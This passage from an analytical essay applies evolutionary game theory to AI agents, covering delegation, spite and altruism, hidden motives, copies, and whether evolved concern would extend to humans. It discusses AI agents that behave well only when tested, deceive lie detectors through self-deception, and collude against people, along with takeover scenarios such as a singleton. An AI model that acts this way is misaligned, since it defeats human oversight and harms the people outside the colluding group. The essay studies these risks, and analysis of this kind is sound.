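| Half profit, half sales | Half profit, half sales | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When both owners choose the weight that is best given the other's choice, the weight on profit is

γ = 1 − (b − c)/(5c)

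which is 1/2 here. Each firm then produces 2 and earns 2. Both owners would be better off if they had both asked for profit, but neither can gain by returning to it alone. With stronger demand the weight can even be negative. If b were 14, it would be −0.2, so each manager would be rewarded for sales and penalized for profit.

The economist Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that businesses were unlikely to survive for long unless their behaviour came close to maximizing returns. Alger and Weibull conclude from Fershtman and Judd's result that this claim needs careful interpretation, because the managers of successful firms may not be trying to maximize profit. The same caution applies to AI agents, because an owner who wants only profit may do best with an agent that has a different goal.

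This is not entirely reassuring, because the agent's other goal in this example is growth. Competition gives owners a reason to give their agents a desire to expand that the owners don't share. In the complements game, by contrast, owners would earn more by choosing agents with an altruism weight of 1/3. Both results require the rival to know the agent's goal. In the growth example, a rival that didn't know it would keep producing 1.67, and a firm whose agent put half the weight on sales would earn 2.53 instead of the 2.78 it would earn with an agent that cared only about profit.

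Selection can reach the same result without planning by owners. Heller and Mohlin mention 1999 work by Dufwenberg and Güth on firms whose preference for large sales evolves. In a large population of firms that inherit different weights and meet in random pairs, the stable weight would again be 1/2. As before, a weight is stable only if no firm with a different weight would earn more against a firm that has it.

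When there are few firms, selection favours different goals from the ones owners would choose. Suppose the two firms are the only ones, and the goal of the firm that earns more replaces the other's. Selection then favours any increase in output that hurts the rival more than the firm itself. Output rises until each firm produces 2.5, where the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. Owners who care about their own profit would never choose such goals, so deliberate choice by owners can protect against the worst results of competition.

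### Power that agents gain alone

When an agent's success depends only on its own actions, its unusual motives can't help it by influencing a partner, and any that change its behaviour reduce its fitness. Bostrom's scenarios are most convincing in this setting. A mind that spends its time on music gets less done, and nobody responds in a way that makes up for it.

Bostrom considers whether music or play might survive as a signal of hidden qualities, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, partly because advanced minds could hire auditors to inspect such qualities directly, which would take fewer resources than an extravagant display. Inspection could therefore help agents whose conscience others can verify, while removing one of the remaining uses for art.

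When an agent is isolated, selection is less likely to remove altruism than a love of music, because altruism doesn't change behaviour when there is nobody to help. Selection would begin to remove altruism only if the agent could help others who gave nothing back.

It is unclear how much power AI agents could gain alone. At present, an AI system spreads mainly through interactions with people, who choose to use, copy or fund it. An agent that ran its own factories and power plants would depend less on others. Bostrom also points to resources in space that nobody yet owns, but two agents that wanted the same resources would still have to take account of each other.

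### Contests over resources

When agents do interact, the effect of visible motives depends on how their efforts affect each other. AI agents working on a joint project may make each other more productive, which favours altruism. If they compete for the same customers or the same limited supply of chips, more effort by one often lowers the return to another, which favours spite.

Pure power-seekers are safest in contests over a fixed total. Suppose two agents divide 10 units of computing capacity in a symmetric game. A selfish agent that can see its partner's strategy could copy it, which would give each of them 5 on average. Its best response must earn at least that much, so the partner can't average more than 5, whatever its motives. Selfish agents also average 5 with each other, so no rare type can gain an advantage over them. A secret handshake doesn't help, because two agents of that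 type still have only 10 units to share.

Selection works across a whole population, so two agents that cooperate can both gain at the expense of the others, even when one agent's share of power can grow only if another's shrinks. Their interaction is a contest over a fixed total only if they are the sole competitors or if nothing they do together affects their combined share.

Real conflicts also tend to destroy some of what the parties are fighting over. Hendrycks warns that arms races between AIs would waste resources. A dispute in which both sides lose by fighting resembles the hawk-dove game, and a pure power-seeker in that position would give way to an opponent that was certain to fight. Selection in such disputes therefore works against pure power-seekers, but the agents that replace some of them are more dangerous.

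A power-seeker could protect itself by refusing to respond to commitments. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that an agent that always makes its best response can be forced into an action that suits the other party, and that it can avoid this by committing to an action of its own. This policy might be easy to build into software. But an agent that used it would do badly against an opponent with the same policy, and an agent that followed it even when this reduced its power would no longer be a pure power-seeker.

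### Whether AI agents can see each other's motives

Software should in principle be easier to inspect than a human mind. Bostrom imagines advanced agents that use mind-scanning to prove they have permanently committed to an alliance. The proof-searching programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied can already do something similar.

Modern AI systems are much harder to read because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Hendrycks thinks these networks may remain too complex for people to understand fully, even if other networks help inspect them. Someone with a copy of an agent's weights may therefore still not know what it wants. Companies may also keep weights secret from rivals, so an agent's owner could inspect it but the agents it deals with couldn't. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that even when code is readable, a model may misjudge what a program will do.

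Agents could instead learn about each other from experience. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites earlier results showing that, under certain conditions, players in repeated games who update their beliefs correctly come to predict each other accurately. It uses these results to defend the assumption that motives are visible. But past behaviour is a poor guide if an agent is waiting for a better opportunity. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and polluted more on the road.

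Testing can even make this problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents have selfish goals and ten of them can recognize a test. Each round of testing removes half of the others and none of the ten. After seven rounds, fewer than eight of the others are left, so most of the survivors are agents that behave well only when someone is checking. Nearly all the selfish agents are gone, but those that remain are harder to find.

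An agent can mislead people without intending to. Hendrycks draws on the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. An AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was good for people could pass a perfect lie detector.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, an efficient outcome that isn't an equilibrium survives only if deception takes enough effort relative to its chance of success. AI could reduce that effort. Each person has to learn to deceive, but once one AI system has a method that works, copying it to others may take very little effort. Methods of detection are just as easy to copy, so it isn't clear which side would gain. The competing agents in *Evolving Deception* drifted towards deception, which gives some reason for concern.

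If motives stay hidden, the theory generally favours selfishness in a large population whose members meet at random. Heller and Mohlin mention one exception, from Frenkel, Heller and Teper, in which several biases can survive together even when nobody can observe them, because each roughly compensates for the errors the others cause. This requires a selection process in which types with higher fitness don't always grow faster. Such a process might describe AI development while companies are still unsure which systems work best, but the result gives no reason to expect the surviving biases to be kind.

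### Copies and the number of competitors

Selection needn't favour selfishness when motives are hidden if agents mostly meet their own kind, and AI agents seem well suited to this. Anyone with access to a model can make thousands of identical copies, and copies that meet only each other have an assortment index of 1. If a rare variant spent 80 per cent of its interactions with its own copies, the stable degree of morality would be 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma where strangers always defect, such agents would cooperate 78 per cent of the time.

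A model being very common doesn't establish this, because the index depends on whether a rare variant meets other copies of itself. If a company adapts a model and puts 10,000 copies to work on one project, they will mostly meet each other, but they may hardly ever meet if the company sends each copy to a different customer. Copies of the same model with different instructions may also have different motives. Hendrycks adds that an agent might avoid making exact clones, because an opponent that found a weakness in one could exploit it in all of them.

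Assortment also allows selfishness between lineages. A thousand copies that share everything among themselves could still compete ruthlessly with everyone else. Hendrycks focuses on the spread of information, and from that point of view their cooperation is itself a form of selfishness. He compares it to a worker bee dying to defend the hive, which helps preserve the information the bee shares with its relatives. A critic can fairly reply that no individual copy is a pure power-seeker, though this may make little difference to people outside the lineage.

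The number of competitors also matters and may be much smaller than the number of running agents. If a company updates all copies of its model at once, selection acts on the model and the company rather than on each copy. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents, because users have different needs and varied groups are more resilient. If he is right, any advantage from harming a single rival would be negligible.

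If five agents with hidden motives played the complements game in pairs and competed only with each other, selection would favour mildly spiteful behaviour, equivalent to an altruism weight of −1/4. Each agent would choose an effort of 6.15 and earn 42.60, compared with 44.44 for selfish agents in a large population. But with so few competitors, chance has more influence and people have a better opportunity to choose each agent's goals. Hendrycks argues that the strength of selection depends on how fast agents adapt, how many different agents there are and how intensely they compete. A world with a few slowly changing models would score low on the first two.

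Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level and no competitors, could control evolution permanently. It might be a world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. It could tax activities that threaten to displace what people value and subsidize the rest. If one country did this alone, he thinks it would fall behind countries that cared only about output. His argument leaves out that a country's visible commitments could change how others treat it, but this would help only with policies that gave other countries a reason to respond.

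### Whom the evolved concern would cover

Even if selection favoured altruistic, reciprocal or moral AI agents, they might not care about people. The models explain concern for those who can respond or who are of the same type, and Hendrycks argues that people will eventually fit neither description.

Hendrycks writes that reciprocity makes sense for AIs only while people can benefit them. Humans often cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. Kin selection wouldn't lead AIs to help people either, because AIs would have far more in common with one another than with us. (Hendrycks reverses the condition for kin selection, which requires the cost of helping divided by the benefit to be less than the relatedness.) If groups of AIs competed, those that supported people who contributed nothing would be at a disadvantage.

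The theory of assortment suggests the same, since the stable degree of morality, κ, can differ between kinds of interaction. An agent that often met its own kind among AIs might develop a κ of 0.8 in those interactions. No AI variant could meet its own kind among people, so the stable κ in interactions with them would be zero. The parochial preference that wins in Wang and Wu's model of partner choice similarly leaves out other types.

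For now, people decide which AI systems to buy, connect to their accounts and supply with electricity. This makes them like the truster in the trust game, where a trustee with a visible conscience earns 2 and one without it earns 1. Ao and Wu's reply to Hendrycks uses a similar argument, that an AI people can trust may gain more from their cooperation than it loses by giving up profitable crimes.

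Hendrycks could accept this and still expect it to be temporary. An honest agent earns 2 by being trusted. If an AI agent could earn 2.5 without anyone's trust, a conscience would no longer be an advantage. Altruism towards people who couldn't respond would then lower an agent's fitness, with nothing to offset the loss.

Cooperation among AI agents could also harm people directly. Suppose that in the complements game every unit of effort does one unit of damage to outsiders. Two selfish agents do 13.33 units of damage, two altruists with the stable weight do 15, and two agents with a secret handshake do 20. If the agents are firms setting prices, their altruism towards each other is a form of collusion against customers. Spite can help customers, since the firms in Fershtman and Judd's model produce more and charge less when competition makes them aggressive. How kindly agents treat each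 other is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders benefit, which depends on what the agents are doing.

Bullies would be worse than pure power-seekers for almost anyone who had to deal with them. A pure power-seeker stops fighting when fighting reduces its power, so people can deter it or offer it a trade. A bully is committed to fighting even then, so self-interested people would have to give way.

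Hendrycks proposes a defence he calls an AI Leviathan, an alliance of AIs and people that would act together against any agent that tried to dominate the rest. It resembles a population whose members play dove with the peaceful and hawk with everyone else. Committed hawks can't invade such a population. But the alliance works only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might decide to cooperate against the people. Hendrycks concedes that people may have little to offer the AIs in return for their cooperation.

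One possible answer is for people to make the agreement while they still have something to offer. In Bostrom's account of a future war over resources, rival coalitions bargain for the support of those who haven't yet chosen a side, and members can bind themselves permanently and verifiably. Some of the less competitive minds make a good deal with the side that later wins. They remain safe even once their allies no longer need them, because no member can change its allegiance.
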